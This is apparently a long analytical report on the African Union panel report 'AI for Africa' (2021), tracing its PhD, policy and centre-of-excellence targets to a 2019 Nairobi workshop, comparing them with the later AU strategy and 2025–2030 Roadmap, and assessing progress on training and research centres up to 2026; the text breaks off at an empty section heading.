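# Skills, research centres and infrastructure in the African Union panel report "AI for Africa" (2021), chaired by Yaye Kène Gassama

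## The panel, its report and the origin of its targets

*AI for Africa* is AUDA-NEPAD's August 2021 report on how African governments can use artificial intelligence (AI) for social and economic development. AUDA-NEPAD is the development agency of the African Union (AU), to which all 55 African states belong. It grew out of an older programme, the New Partnership for Africa's Development (NEPAD). The agency hosts the expert panel that produced the report, the African Union High-Level Panel on Emerging Technologies (APET), chaired by the Senegalese biotechnologist Yaye Kène Gassama. The panel wants governments to train AI researchers, found research centres, teach computing from primary school onwards and pay for the networks, data and computers this requires.

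Most of the report is general advice, which is hard to hold anyone to, but the executive summary sets targets with numbers and dates: 400 African PhDs in AI and related fields within five years, AI policies in at least 30 countries over the same period, and an AI centre of excellence (a centre for research and training) in each African country by 2030. The panel took these targets, and much of the wording around them, from a three-day workshop held in Nairobi in April 2019, and some of them changed meaning in the process.

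### Gassama and the panel

Gassama is a professor of plant biotechnology at Université Cheikh Anta Diop de Dakar. The doctoral theses listed under her name in the university's staff directory, *Annuaire des chercheurs*, are on baobab populations and a gum-producing tree. *Celle qui fait pousser le riz en milieu sale*, a profile on the Senegalese news site SenePlus, covers her work on growing rice in salty conditions. She said there that her training in biotechnology, agronomy and forestry had genetic improvement in common. According to *Prof Yaye Kene Gassama*, a biography from the crop research institute ICRISAT, she was Senegal's minister of scientific research in 2005, studied the neem tree against malaria and worked to get girls into science and mathematics. ISAAA AfriCenter's *Prof. Yaye Kene Gassama* adds that she chaired the council of African science ministers, ran Senegal's agency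 for applied research and advised the United Nations Environment Programme on biosafety law.

Gassama's own views on AI are hard to establish, as a non-exhaustive search in French and English found no speech or interview in which she discusses it. The topics of a SenePlus video interview, *Yaye Kene Gassama, femme de science*, include girls' education, her studies in France and her encounter with Sufism. The nearest thing to a personal statement on technology policy is her set of slides for a UN commission, *African Union High Level Panel for Emerging Technologies (APET)* (Gassama, 2018). The slides cover drones for farming, small local power grids and gene drives (genetic changes that spread through a wild population, here malaria mosquitoes), but not AI. For putting these technologies to use, she listed research, infrastructure, education, regulation, entrepreneurship and public awareness,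 and she called on governments, development partners and companies to take the lead. The AI report uses much the same headings three years later. This is consistent with the emphasis being partly hers, but almost any science-policy document has the same emphasis, so the slides are weak evidence.

The panel originated in January 2016, when AU heads of state told what was then the NEPAD Agency to set up a system for getting expert advice on technology. That December, the chair of the AU Commission, Nkosazana Dlamini Zuma, appointed ten experts to the panel (NEPAD, *African Union Commission appoints High Level African Panel on Emerging Technologies*, 2016). Gassama co-chaired it with Calestous Juma, a Harvard professor of international development who has since died. The 2021 report opens with a tribute to him and names Gassama as the only chair.

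The panel chose AI as a topic only after it was formed. "There is no predetermined priority area," Aggrey Ambali, the agency's head of science and technology, said in the SciDev.Net article *Panel formed to advise Africa on use of technologies*. According to AUDA-NEPAD's page about APET, the panel then ran a survey and picked ten technologies, including AI, water purification and 3D printing. It began with gene drives, drones and small grids, and heads of state endorsed its recommendations on those three at the AU summit of January 2018. The page still lists AI among the technologies under analysis, so it does not show whether the AI report ever received a similar endorsement.

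### Whose views the report holds

The ten original panel members came mainly from biology, medicine, agriculture and science administration. Only one, the Nigerian systems engineer Oye Ibidapo-Obe, worked in a field close to computing, and he died before the report was published. The panel needed other people for the AI content, and the 2021 report credits a research and drafting team of nineteen. The team included the computer scientists Thomas Meyer and Deshen Moodley of the University of Cape Town, the philosopher Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem of the University of Pretoria, and Vukosi Marivate, also of Pretoria. Marivate's entry also lists the Deep Learning Indaba, a gathering of African machine-learning researchers. Seven of the nineteen were at South African universities and six worked for AUDA-NEPAD. The credits do not show who wrote which chapter.

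The credits page lists the panel, its secretariat, and African experts and researchers on AI as the "authors". A notice on rights and permissions says the findings are "entirely those of the authors" and need not represent the view of AUDA-NEPAD or of AU member states. This is a slightly odd disclaimer for the agency to make, given that its staff made up a third of the drafting team and, with colleagues from the AU Commission, the whole secretariat. In describing how APET works, AUDA-NEPAD says the secretariat may research and write, but attributes the conclusions and recommendations only to the panel members. Under either rule, the report's recommendations are the panel's, and AU membership did not commit any African government to them. The report does not show which parts Gassama pressed for.

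The distinction became more important once the AU had its own strategy. AUDA-NEPAD's *Pioneering Africa's AI Future* announced that the agency and the panel would spend a week in Addis Ababa with invited experts to finish drafting an "AU-AI Continental Strategy". But the African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024) names the AU Commission's department for infrastructure and energy as the lead and lists AUDA-NEPAD staff among the contributors, including Lukovi Seke, a drafter of the 2021 report. Meanwhile, the panel continued its own work. AUDA-NEPAD (2024) published a continental roadmap with nearly the same disclaimer as in 2021. The later version, AUDA-NEPAD's *Regulation and Responsible Adoption of AI for Africa* (2025), called the 2025–2030 Roadmap here, again lists Gassama as chair of the panel.

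### The Nairobi workshop

The workshop ran from 3 to 5 April 2019 and was meant to start a "network of excellence" among AI researchers in sub-Saharan Africa. It was part of Artificial Intelligence for Development (AI4D), a donor programme led by Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC). The IDRC organised the workshop with the Swedish development agency, the Knowledge for All Foundation and Strathmore University in Nairobi. According to the event's page, *Network of Excellence in Artificial Intelligence for Development (AI4D) 2019* (2019), it aimed to survey the field in Africa, gather material for a research roadmap and get researchers in different countries working together.

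Sixty African and international experts attended the workshop. AI4D's summary, *A roadmap for artificial intelligence for development in Africa*, presents the results speculatively, as proposals from a discussion, and introduces the figures with "what would happen if" and "imagine if". It mentions the 400 PhDs alongside one participant's remark that Africa should formalise AI training and recruitment, and describes the centres of excellence as a "hope". It does not cost the proposals, count the doctorates that already existed or explain how the figures follow from a need. This is acceptable in a workshop summary, which is meant to prompt action, and the organisers expected to keep refining the vision with many others. However, later readers have no analysis behind the figures to consult.

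The executive summary of 2021 follows the write-up closely.

| Target | AI4D on the Nairobi workshop | AUDA-NEPAD, executive summary, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorates | "a pipeline of 400 African PhDs", in five years | "the creation of 400 African PhDs", in five years |
| Policies | "grow AI-specific policies to at least 30 African countries", in five years | the same words, in five years |
| Centres of excellence | a hope of one "in every African country by 2030" | a call for them "in each African country by 2030" |
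| Investment | US$1 billion, from universities, companies and other public interest institutions | "a collective investment by African Member States", with no sum |

The sentences around the shared figures show that the 2021 summary reworded an existing text, rather than that two groups had listened to the same people. Where AI4D wrote of a need to "channel investments toward prioritized solutions", the 2021 summary has a need to "gutter investments toward prioritised solutions". The "pipeline" of degree programmes became a "conduit", and "rapidly growing megacities" became "hastily developing megacities". Someone had replaced words with synonyms, working from either the AI4D write-up or a closely related text such as the workshop's notes. Both versions also warn African governments against the "copy-and-paste" of policy frameworks "made-in-the-North".

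The 2021 report does not mention the workshop or AI4D. The only IDRC publication among the 99 entries in its bibliography is an April 2018 white paper by Matthew Smith and Sujaya Neupane, which cannot be the source of the targets because it predates the workshop by a year. The numbers appear in the report's summary but not in its ten chapters. The chapter on skills calls for doctoral training and mentions centres of excellence, and the last chapter proposes national AI institutes, but neither includes the figures of 400 and 30 or the 2030 deadline.

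### What the borrowing changed

The doctoral target in "AI for Africa" is harder to meet than the earlier AI4D versions. AI4D Describes both a continent with more than 400 PhDs in AI and machine learning and a pipeline of 400. The first could include people who already had their degrees, and the second could consist of enrolled students. "AI for Africa" refers to the "creation" of 400, which most naturally means 400 new graduates. Since a doctorate usually takes three years or more, nearly all of them would have had to start within about two years of publication to finish within five. Spread evenly, 400 is about seven for each AU member state, or 80 a year for the continent.

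In Nairobi, the target was a billion dollars from universities, the private sector and other public interest institutions. "AI for Africa" instead sets a target of "collective investment" by African member states and gives no amount. A reader could check whether a billion dollars had arrived, but almost any spending would meet the 2021 target, and no finance ministry could put it in a budget.

The 2021 report restarted the five-year period for the PhDs and the policies, with almost the same wording. Counted from the workshop, the deadline was April 2024; counted from publication, it was August 2026. A date in between could also be justified, because parts of the report were a year old when it came out. It refers to a Russian AI strategy expected "by mid-June of 2020" and calls Cyril Ramaphosa the AU's new chairperson, an office he took up in February 2020 and had left by the time of publication.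 August 2026 is the fair date to use because it is the most generous and follows the date on the report, but it too has passed. Only the deadline for the centres of excellence did not change, which cut the time available from more than eleven years to a little over nine.

The clearest error concerns Kenya. In 2019 AI4D observed that, of 46 sub-Saharan states, only Kenya had an AI task force working towards a national strategy. The 2021 summary describes Kenya as the only one "amongst all the AU Member States". This extends the claim to nine more countries, including those in North Africa, and moves it forward two years, with no sign that anyone checked it. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the report's chapters. Chapter 1 lists Tunisia alongside Kenya among the countries issuing AI strategies or declarations, while chapter 5 states that no African country has a specific AI strategy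 yet. The chapters also give different dates for the Kenyan task force, 2018 in one and 2019 in another. The target of 30 national policies therefore has no reliable starting count.

The earlier Nairobi text and "AI for Africa" both describe a "centre of excellence" vaguely, as a place that helps to incubate ideas and foster communities of practice. Neither sets a minimum for staff, budget or equipment, so a national laboratory would qualify and a university seminar might too.

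### Compute and the three grades of progress

Compute is the processing power needed to train an AI system, which means fitting it to data, and then to run it. Most of it today comes from graphics processors (GPUs) in large data centres. These chips do many simple calculations at once, and neural networks consist largely of such calculations. Chapter 6 of "AI for Africa" puts weak computing first among the obstacles to AI in Africa and names the cost of GPU hardware as a barrier to wider use. According to chapter 8, however, several aspects of AI need only intellect and "few computing resources to jumpstart". Both statements can be true, for different kinds of work. A student can adapt a small model on a single GPU, while training a large language model from scratch can occupy thousands of them for weeks. Saying that a country has compute therefore means little without saying how much.

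Claims of progress have a similar problem, since news reports can describe a speech, a budget line or a working laboratory as a new AI centre. This report calls a project "announced" when somebody in a position to deliver it has promised it, "funded" when a government, donor or company has committed the money, and "operating" when it exists and people use it. In January 2024, for example, Senegal's president, Macky Sall, promised the national academy of sciences, where Gassama is a vice-president, 200 million CFA francs (about €305,000) towards an inter-university chair in AI, according to SenePlus' *Macky Sall promet deux cent millions de FCFA a l’ANSTS*. On that evidence the chair was announced, but Sall left office less than three months later, and it would count as funded only after a transfer or a budget entry. A doctoral scholarship scheme can also be announced or funded, but only completed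 doctorates count towards the target of 400.

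## What the report recommends, and what later plans changed

The panel spread its recommendations over several chapters of AUDA-NEPAD's 2021 report. In chapter 10, the formal list, the panel asks each AU member state to write a national AI strategy and proposes six things to include. Chapter 5 separately lists twenty policy proposals, many of which do not reappear in chapter 10, and chapters 7 to 9 add more on schools, research and young people. Together, the recommendations cover most of what a country would need to build an AI sector, but the panel rarely says who should act, by when or at what cost.

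### Skills

The panel recommends teaching basic coding to all learners from as early as primary school (chapter 10). It also asks schools to teach computing, including AI, so that pupils become "smarter users and developers" (chapter 9), and recommends lessons in social analysis to help pupils deal with the ethical and social effects of AI (chapter 7).

The panel wants university computer science departments to update their courses fast enough to keep up with research. Their graduates would adapt AI to local conditions and develop basic AI courses for students of other subjects. Universities would also review their degrees with industry (chapter 9) and offer programmes in computing, AI, data science and AI ethics, up to doctoral level. Workers whose jobs change would get short courses and certificates. Governments would pay for research on retraining and use AI to predict when people will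 need it (chapter 7).

In chapter 10 the panel calls computer science departments the "custodians of AI", but in chapter 7 it wants the strict separation of disciplines and faculties to become obsolete. Most of the drafters probably meant that a university could strengthen one department and share its courses widely, but the chapter 7 proposal would mean reorganising whole institutions.

The panel bases its case for including women and girls on a few figures in chapter 7. Women make up less than 30% of the world's researchers and less than 22% of people in AI-related fields, and the gap is wider among French-speaking researchers than English-speaking ones. In South Africa, the only African country with data in the source the panel used, women held 28% of AI professorships, compared with a world average of 20%. The panel also expects automation to hit clerical and bank-teller jobs, which women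 mostly hold. In chapter 5, it recommends that all initiatives include "substantial percentages" of women and girls, but it does not give a percentage.

The panel attributes brain drain to a lack of jobs, research opportunities and funding. Chapter 9 proposes mentorship networks and unspecified "robust resources" to help graduates build careers in Africa. Chapter 8 is more useful because it addresses the causes, suggesting professorships, money for young faculty, research networks and easier movement of researchers between African countries.

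The panel proposes its largest training target in chapter 5, where it says 50 million young Africans could be skilled in AI, data science and related technologies by 2063, the end date of the AU's fifty-year development plan, Agenda 2063. Spread evenly from 2021, that is about 1.2 million people a year. The panel does not define "skilled", so a weekend course and a master's degree might both count, and the difficulty of the target depends almost entirely on the level of training required.

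### Institutes and centres of excellence

Chapter 10's section on "national AI infrastructure" gives forums, societies, networks and institutes as examples, but not data centres or computers. One approach the panel suggests is a national AI institute that develops skills and policy and coordinates the country's AI work. The panel's model for this is South Africa's Centre for AI Research (CAIR), a national research network.

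A network is a fairly modest model because it relies on existing research groups. But the panel's count of AI publications suggests that many African countries had hardly any such groups.

In chapter 9, the panel proposes that centres of excellence grow out of master's programmes. A country starts a master's in AI or data science, the programme becomes the core of a centre, and some of its students go on to doctorates. The panel's main example is the African Master's in Machine Intelligence in Kigali, which it would copy elsewhere if it proves effective. This order is sensible but slow. A university that began designing a master's degree in August 2021 would have needed perhaps a year to open it, another year or two to produce graduates, and at least three more for some of them to complete PhDs. Few of the 400 doctorates could have come from new centres within five years, so nearly all of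 them depended on universities that already trained doctoral students.

Above the national institutes, the panel wants the AU to found an African Institute for AI. It lists three tasks for it:

- set up an AI network between African universities
- keep a repository of key software tools and help people get expertise and training in them
- establish best practice and advise on policy and regulation.

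The panel left the institute's form and structure to an Africa AI Forum that South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, had proposed. It did not suggest a host country, a staff size or a budget.

### Infrastructure and data

The panel uses its strongest language on physical infrastructure in chapter 4, where it calls investment in connectivity a "sine qua non" and warns that without reliable, affordable communications and power only "a few privileged elites" will benefit from AI. In chapter 6, it sees some short-term hope for computing in cloud services, which let users rent distant computers, but expects them to become limiting as data volumes grow. It says only that "mechanisms need to be identified" to provide GPUs and other costly equipment.

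The report's concrete hardware proposals, both in chapter 5, are an African supercomputing project for research in medicine, genomics, agriculture and transport, and investment in accelerators, the specialised chips that speed up AI calculations. Neither appears in chapter 10. In chapter 4, the panel suggests that channelling Africa's natural resources into manufacturing could make AI much cheaper. It offers no evidence for this, and I would not put much weight on it, since designing and fabricating advanced chips costs far more than the minerals in them.

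The data proposals are better developed. In chapter 8, the panel asks Africans to build their own datasets, store them securely and use them on African problems. It also asks governments for shared public datasets that developers can use to train and test systems. According to chapter 5, each state should publish open data, as Ghana does through its Open Data Initiative, and the AU should combine the national collections under a common standard. The panel points out in chapter 10 that governments already hold much of the data, so this would cost less than most of the other proposals. The hard part would be getting ministries to release records in a usable form without exposing personal information.

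### Money and partnerships

The panel wants governments to fund research, give companies incentives to develop AI and support small firms entering the field (chapter 10). It also wants governments to buy AI systems for public services and let local companies and researchers test their products in those services (chapter 8). Buying AI systems is one of the report's more practical ideas, because a government contract gives a young company income and a customer it can cite when selling to others, and ministries can pay from their existing budgets.

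In chapter 8 the panel also asks companies to invest in research, work with universities and help train the next generation of engineers. For schools, it suggests industrial tours, donated computer laboratories, scholarships and quiz competitions. In chapter 5 it proposes an AU fund for AI start-ups and incentives for foreign businesses to outsource AI work to Africa, on the model of Indian software development. It also asks governments, in a single line, to consider a universal basic income once AI is more widespread, which could easily cost more than everything else in the report combined.

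### How specific the proposals are

None of the main proposals has a cost. The table shows what the panel did specify.

| Proposal | Place in the report | Number | Date | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorates | Executive summary | 400 | Five years | Not named |
| National AI policies | Executive summary | At least 30 countries | Five years | African countries |
| Centres of excellence | Executive summary | One in each country | 2030 | Not named |
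| Young people with AI skills | Chapter 5 | 50 million | 2063 | Not named |
| Supercomputing project | Chapter 5 | None | None | Not named |
| Start-up fund | Chapter 5 | None | None | African Union |
| Continental open data | Chapter 5 | None | None | African Union |
| Coding in schools | Chapter 10 | All learners | None | National governments |
| National AI institutes | Chapter 10 | One per country, as an option | None | National governments |
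| African Institute for AI | Chapter 10 | One | None | African Union |

Most of the report's numerical proposals have no one assigned to carry them out. Only the policy target has both a deadline and a responsible party, which is identified only broadly, as "African countries."

The panel could have made rough costings from two figures in its report. One is Canada's commitment of $125 million over five years to research capacity and centres of excellence. The other is the recommendation in the Lagos Plan of Action, an African development plan of 1980, to spend 1% of GDP on science and technology. The panel did not scale the Canadian figure to an African country or propose what share of the 1% should go to AI.

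In chapter 4, the panel recommends judging any AI technology by four conditions: a development need that triggers it, a large potential impact, feasibility with the available resources, and manageable risks. The panel writes that feasibility "should not be in doubt". It meant the test for technologies rather than policies, but applying it to the supercomputer or the African Institute would have forced the panel to estimate what each would need. The panel also recommends building skills in phases (chapter 9) and including indicators of progress in national strategies (chapter 10), but it specifies neither the phases nor the indicators.

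It is reasonable not to set a single budget or timetable for national programmes, because the 55 countries differ so much. The panel makes this point in chapter 10, where it ties the contents of each strategy to the country's readiness and resources. But these differences do not explain the missing details for the African Institute, the AU fund or the continental data project, each of which the AU would run as a single programme for all the countries.

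### Tensions and errors

The chapters conflict on what should come first. Chapter 6 starts with weak computing, but in chapter 8 the panel writes that Africa "must first address the fundamentals", meaning internet access, electricity and the governance of information technology. Taken literally, this would delay most of the programme in countries with poor electricity supply. The panel is very unlikely to have intended that, given its deadlines. Still, a finance minister who can pay for either rural power lines or an AI institute will not learn from the report which to choose.

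The panel acknowledges in chapter 7 that Africa lacks skilled teachers and money for schools, and it hopes personalised educational software will help. But such software needs devices, electricity and usually an internet connection, which the schools with the fewest teachers are also likely to lack.

The panel is also somewhat ambivalent about foreign money and employers. In chapter 8 it calls it unfortunate that foreign companies lead and mostly sponsor Africa's notable AI efforts, and in chapter 9 it does not want young Africans merely "acting as support for outside technologies". But it also wants partners from other continents to help fund research, and the outsourcing proposal would have Africans do AI work for foreign clients. Outsourcing might be a reasonable first step, since it would let people earn from global demand without emigrating, but the panel does not make that argument.

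In chapter 6 and the conclusion, the panel attributes to the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) an estimate that AI could raise world GDP by 14%, or $115.7 trillion, by 2030. The dollar amount is almost certainly a typo for $15.7 trillion, which the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) gives alongside the same percentage, citing PwC's 2017 study *Sizing the Prize*. If $115.7 trillion were 14% of the world economy, the whole would be about $826 trillion, several times any plausible figure, whereas $15.7 trillion implies a plausible total of about $112 trillion.

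The African Union's strategy attributes to PwC an estimate that Africa could gain as much as $1.5 trillion from AI, which it equates with 6% of African GDP. This would require an African GDP of $25 trillion, but the strategy puts the combined GDP of the African free trade area at about $3.4 trillion. The 2021 report gives a similar PwC estimate, 5.6% or $1.2 trillion, but for Africa, Oceania and some Asian markets together. I suspect the strategy uses a figure for this larger group as if it covered Africa alone. Neither document therefore has a usable PwC estimate of what Africa would gain, which matters for plans that justify spending by the expected return.

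Other mistakes in the 2021 report affect its account of Africa's starting point. Chapter 9 contradicts itself by describing five African countries with more than 1,500 AI publications each, then saying that one "of those countries" has 127 and that the rest of the continent has none. Chapter 5 says that no African country has a specific AI strategy, but according to the African Union, Mauritius published one in 2018.

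The editing was also poor. One published table still contains an editor's complaint, "The number order on this table does not make sense". Chapter 10 is missing a section on regulation that is announced in the chapter and listed on the contents page. These problems don't make coding lessons or open data a bad idea, but they do suggest that nobody checked the report closely before publication, and that its figures need checking before anyone reuses them.

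### The Continental AI Strategy

The AU's Executive Council adopted the Continental AI Strategy in Accra in July 2024, giving it a political standing that the panel's report lacked. The African Union lists the 2021 report among earlier initiatives, and much of the panel's programme reappears in the strategy: skills from school to the workplace, support for women and girls, policies to keep talent in Africa, shared data, research partnerships and better infrastructure.

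A later plan extended the training proposals to people the panel had barely considered, such as school dropouts, unemployed graduates, judges, journalists, members of parliament and diplomats. It also proposed frameworks for what teachers and students should know about AI. For research, it proposed that the AU Commission list existing centres and help them cooperate. The Commission would then designate centres of excellence in subjects such as education, climate adaptation and AI safety. Designating an existing centre is much cheaper than building one in every country, and a small state could use another's expertise, but countries without a centre might remain without one.

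In its later plan, the African Union describes the shortage of GPUs, high-performance computers and data centres in more detail than the panel did, and says that Africa should invest in them. The actions listed under that heading are weaker than this diagnosis, because none requires a government to buy GPUs. They are data laws, shared datasets, studies of infrastructure needs, and forums to encourage investment.

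The main addition is a timetable. After preparations in 2024, the first phase, in 2025 and 2026, concentrates on governance, national strategies, fundraising and training officials. A review follows in 2027. The core projects begin in 2028, which leaves about three years for them, since the strategy's objectives are for 2030. The AU would track progress with an index of AI readiness and an online dashboard.

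### The 2025–2030 Roadmap

AUDA-NEPAD published the Roadmap in February 2025 as a companion to the strategy, setting out steps to implement it. Eight of the nineteen people who drafted the 2021 report worked on the Roadmap, including Vukosi Marivate and Darlington Akogo. Its phases differ slightly from the strategy's. From 2025 to 2027, countries would write regulations, start university training programmes and run pilots in farming, education and health. From 2028 to 2030, they would expand AI in public services, enlarge regional research centres and give universities and start-ups access to supercomputers.

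AUDA-NEPAD's Roadmap recommends high-performance computing centres, data centres dedicated to AI, and cloud services that small users can share. It also calls for solar, wind and hydroelectric power for the data centres, with local grids and energy storage to keep them running through power cuts. The ideas for supercomputing, an AU fund and a continental data project date from 2021, and the Roadmap developed them. The renewable-powered data centres are new, and they address a problem the panel had left open, how to run power-hungry machines where the grid is unreliable. But the Roadmap does not specify how many centres there should be, where they would be or how much computing they would provide.

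The Roadmap is clearer about who does what. AUDA-NEPAD would lead, raise money and run the monitoring dashboard. The AU Commission and Africa's regional economic communities would align policies, and national governments would regulate and invest. Companies and universities would do the research and training. The Roadmap also proposes two funds, one of $100 million for grants and one of $200 million for investment. Some details are still vague. Countries would report their progress to an "AU STYIP Secretariat" according to one page and an "AU AI Secretariat" according to another, and the Roadmap explains neither.

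Later plans dropped the panel's numerical targets. The Roadmap recommends scholarships and mentions PhD programmes, but gives no numbers for either, and it has no target for 50 million skilled young people. It proposes regional centres of excellence instead of one in every country. The African Union's strategy does not mention the 400 doctorates or the centre in every country in its strategic objectives or its sections on skills, research and implementation. In July 2024 the AU counted six countries with stand-alone AI strategies, while the panel's target was at least 30. AUDA-NEPAD kept the number of countries with a strategy as an indicator, but set no target for it.

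The African Institute for AI is also absent from the Roadmap. Some of its work would go to "knowledge hubs", which would connect researchers, and to a new AI Governance Advisory Council, which would give policy advice. No single body would take on the university network, the software repository and the advisory work together.

AUDA-NEPAD does not explain these omissions. There were good reasons to drop the doctoral and every-country targets, since no analysis supported them and they ignored the differences between countries such as Nigeria and the Seychelles. But AUDA-NEPAD did not replace them with better targets. The dashboard would record how many countries have AI strategies and what share of GDP goes to AI research, and without target values nobody could tell from it whether the Roadmap was on course.

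## Progress on training, research centres and university partnerships

The panel set a target of 400 new doctorates in five years, a period that ended in August 2026. There seems to be no count showing whether Africa met the target. It works out to 80 doctorates a year, or about 1.5 for each AU member state, which is not many for Egypt or Nigeria but is out of reach for a country with no doctoral programme in computing.

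### The 400 doctorates

Even a complete register of African theses would not show whether the target had been met, because the panel did not define it fully. The panel replaced the Nairobi "pipeline" with the "creation" of PhDs, gave no starting number, and did not specify whether the degree has to come from an African university. The Deep Learning Indaba's page for Congo-Brazzaville lists one doctoral candidate at the University of the Western Cape in South Africa and another at ENS Paris-Saclay and a university in Singapore. The panel's wording does not make clear whether a degree like the second one counts, or whether the graduate would have to return for it to count.

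It also matters which work counts as AI. The Indaba gives a prize for doctoral work in the computational and statistical sciences at African universities. According to Deep Learning Indaba's *Urunana Impact Report* (2026), the 2025 winner was Lexy Andati of Rhodes University, for a study of a radio galaxy's magnetic field. The runner-up was Geraud Nangue Tasse of the University of the Witwatersrand, for work on reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and reward. Tasse's thesis is plainly AI, but Andati's would count only under a generous reading of "AI and related fields".

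In North America, the Computing Research Association surveys university departments, and Our World in Data's *Total number of AI PhD graduates in US and Canada* (2024) gives a figure for every year from 2010 to 2022. For Africa, the mobile operators' association GSMA found only "limited consolidated evidence" on AI talent in *Talent Landscape Mapping & Pathways for the African AI/LLM Language Models Initiative* (2026). Its consultants counted job adverts, papers and code instead. They found over 5,300 African AI publications in 2025, the most in any year, but the number of doctorates can't be worked out from this, since one student may write several papers and many authors have no PhD.

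In AI4D's *AI in Africa* (2024), the consultancy Genesis Analytics tried to estimate how many people in South Africa, Nigeria and Kenya had studied AI. It assumed that 3% of science and engineering graduates had done so, because AI makes up about 3% of scientific publications, and that a quarter of those were postgraduates. On this method, 100,000 science and engineering graduates include 750 AI postgraduates. This might be adequate for a rough comparison with Europe, but it would give the same percentage for a country with no AI courses, and it does not separate master's students from doctoral students.

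Counts of students are small and partial. The UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) now funds AI4D together with IDRC. Its annual review, *AI for Development* (FCDO, 2025), reports that the programme supported 19 graduate and postgraduate students in the year to March 2025, seven of them women, against a milestone of ten. But the programme covers Asia as well as Africa, the figure does not separate master's from doctoral students, and even 19 African doctorates a year would be less than a quarter of the 80 needed. The African Institute for Mathematical Sciences, a network with centres in six countries, has trained thousands of graduates, according to Gaba's *The African AI landscape*, but its courses are mainly in mathematics and many of its alumni go abroad for their PhDs.

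The largest of these counts comes from the Indaba's August 2025 meeting in Kigali, where 98 of the 988 attendees were doctoral researchers. If a doctorate takes four years and nobody drops out, a continent producing 80 a year needs about 320 doctoral students at any one time. The meeting had almost a third of that number, even though it had three times as many applicants as attendees and drew most heavily on Nigeria, Kenya and Uganda. Morocco and Algeria, which GSMA ranks among the five largest producers of African AI research, probably have many more doctoral students who did not attend. Nobody has measured the full scale of doctoral training in AI in Africa, but on a broad definition the continent may well have met the target. The evidence is too thin to judge whether it has met a stricter one that counts only new graduates of African universities with theses in AI proper.

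### Centres of excellence

The laboratories that AI4D funds at public universities are the closest match to the panel's national centres. In an April 2025 review, FCDO counted 12 of them in 11 countries and wrote that they had become national centres of excellence. Later in the review, however, it listed the laboratories in Nigeria and Ethiopia as "soon to be established", which leaves ten in nine countries.

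| Centre | Main backer | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| AI4D laboratories in Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, Senegal (two), South Africa, Tanzania and Uganda | British and Canadian aid | Operating |
| AI4D laboratories in Burkina Faso and Mali | Canadian aid | Operating |
| AI4D laboratories in Ethiopia and Nigeria | British and Canadian aid | Funded |
| Centre for AI Research (CAIR), South Africa | South African government | Operating |
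| African Research Centre for AI, Republic of Congo | Congolese government and the UN | Opened in 2022, activity unclear |

Nine countries is a minimum, because the African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) names Ethiopia, Morocco, Nigeria and Tunisia among the countries taking steps to define AI policies and set up institutions. Adding those four and Congo gives 14 of the 55 member states, and a few others, such as Egypt, probably belong on the list. To meet the target, governments and donors would have to open centres in about 40 more countries by 2030. AI4D needed more than four years to reach nine, so Africa will almost certainly miss the target unless the AU defines a centre very loosely.

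Most of the laboratories depend on foreign aid. AI4D's first phase began in December 2020 with 20 million Canadian dollars over four years from Canada and Sweden, according to IDRC's *Meet the AI4D Africa partners leading policy research*. The second phase has £63.6 million for 2024 to 2029, of which FCDO pays £53 million. The host universities are public, so African governments presumably pay for many of the buildings and lecturers. But the programme ends in March 2029, before the panel's deadline, and donors can leave sooner. The American aid agency USAID had agreed to co-fund a computing project with AI4D before the US government restructured the agency. CAIR is an exception to the reliance on foreign aid, because South Africa's science department funds it. TechCabal's *Built for us, by us* (2025) lists research posts and master's and doctoral training among CAIR's aims but gives no number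 of graduates.

FCDO gave AI4D an A+ for the first year of the second phase. The results were strongest on policy, with 11 new policies or regulations drawing on the programme's evidence. The programme produced only two peer-reviewed papers, which is reasonable for a first year. The score deserves some caution because FCDO funds the programme and some milestones were evidently too low. For instance, AI4D's researchers involved 66 policymakers in their work, against a planned 20.

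The AU counted six national AI policies in July 2024, against the panel's target of 30. The current total is uncertain but has probably risen, because AI4D's researchers had helped to draft several more by spring 2025.

### The African Research Centre for AI

The AU does not appear to have founded the African Institute for AI. The most likely substitute is the African Research Centre for AI (ARCAI in English, CARIA in French), which the AU Commission mentioned in its draft strategy. The UN Economic Commission for Africa (ECA) and the Republic of Congo, rather than the AU, set up the centre. The centre's aims overlap with the panel's: a coordinated plan for AI education across the continent, links between researchers, and a pan-African AI fund.

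The Congolese AI research centre was inaugurated on 24 February 2022 at a university in Kintélé, a suburb of Brazzaville, and ECA (2022) announced the next day that it was starting operations. The Congolese authorities planned at least six research projects for the following academic year, on subjects from computer vision to robotics, according to Voice of Nigeria's *Congo launches first Artificial Intelligence research centre*. ECA's project page, *AI Research Center, Congo Brazaville*, lists the launch itself as the key result.

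Three and a half years after the launch, Congo's digital minister, Léon Juste Ibombo, announced the creation of the same centre at a forum in China, now with a Chinese research academy as a partner. He also promised a joint laboratory and training programmes (TechAfrica News, *Congo Showcases Digital Infrastructure Gains and AI Ambitions in Xiamen*, 2025). It is hard to see why he would announce the centre's creation if it had been working since 2022.

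The centre has at least one post-holder, since the Indaba's Congo page names its coordinator. But Brazzaville hosted an international conference on AI in higher education in December 2026, and allAfrica's *Enseignement supérieur et IA* (2026) does not mention the centre in its account of the conclusions. One news article is weak evidence, although a continental AI centre in the city's suburbs would have been an obvious topic. Without published figures for students, researchers or completed projects, it would be too generous to describe the centre as "operating".

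### Courses and enrolment

Algeria has the most impressive enrolment figure, with 57,702 students in AI programmes according to *Africa's Largest AI Academic Pipeline, By the Numbers*, published by the trade site AlgeriaTech. If one in a hundred of them eventually completed a doctorate, Algeria alone would exceed the panel's 400. A national training programme has also been running since January 2026, with eight weeks of teaching followed by four weeks on a real project, and the country is training instructors to spread the course further. AlgeriaTech notes that it is not known what happens to the students after they graduate. The enrolment figure also does not show how much AI each programme contains.

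Central Africa is at a much earlier stage. At the Brazzaville conference, the region's higher education ministers adopted a common framework for the responsible use of AI in universities, according to allAfrica's *Les États de la sous-région adoptent un cadre commun* (2026). Participants also asked for better digital training for lecturers and recommended raising public and private funds. The reform has been announced, but the recommendations did not include a budget or the number of lecturers to train.

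These changes concern universities and adults. The panel's proposal to teach coding from primary school would involve far more pupils and teachers, and Algeria's university enrolment does not measure progress on that proposal.

### A laboratory in Ghana

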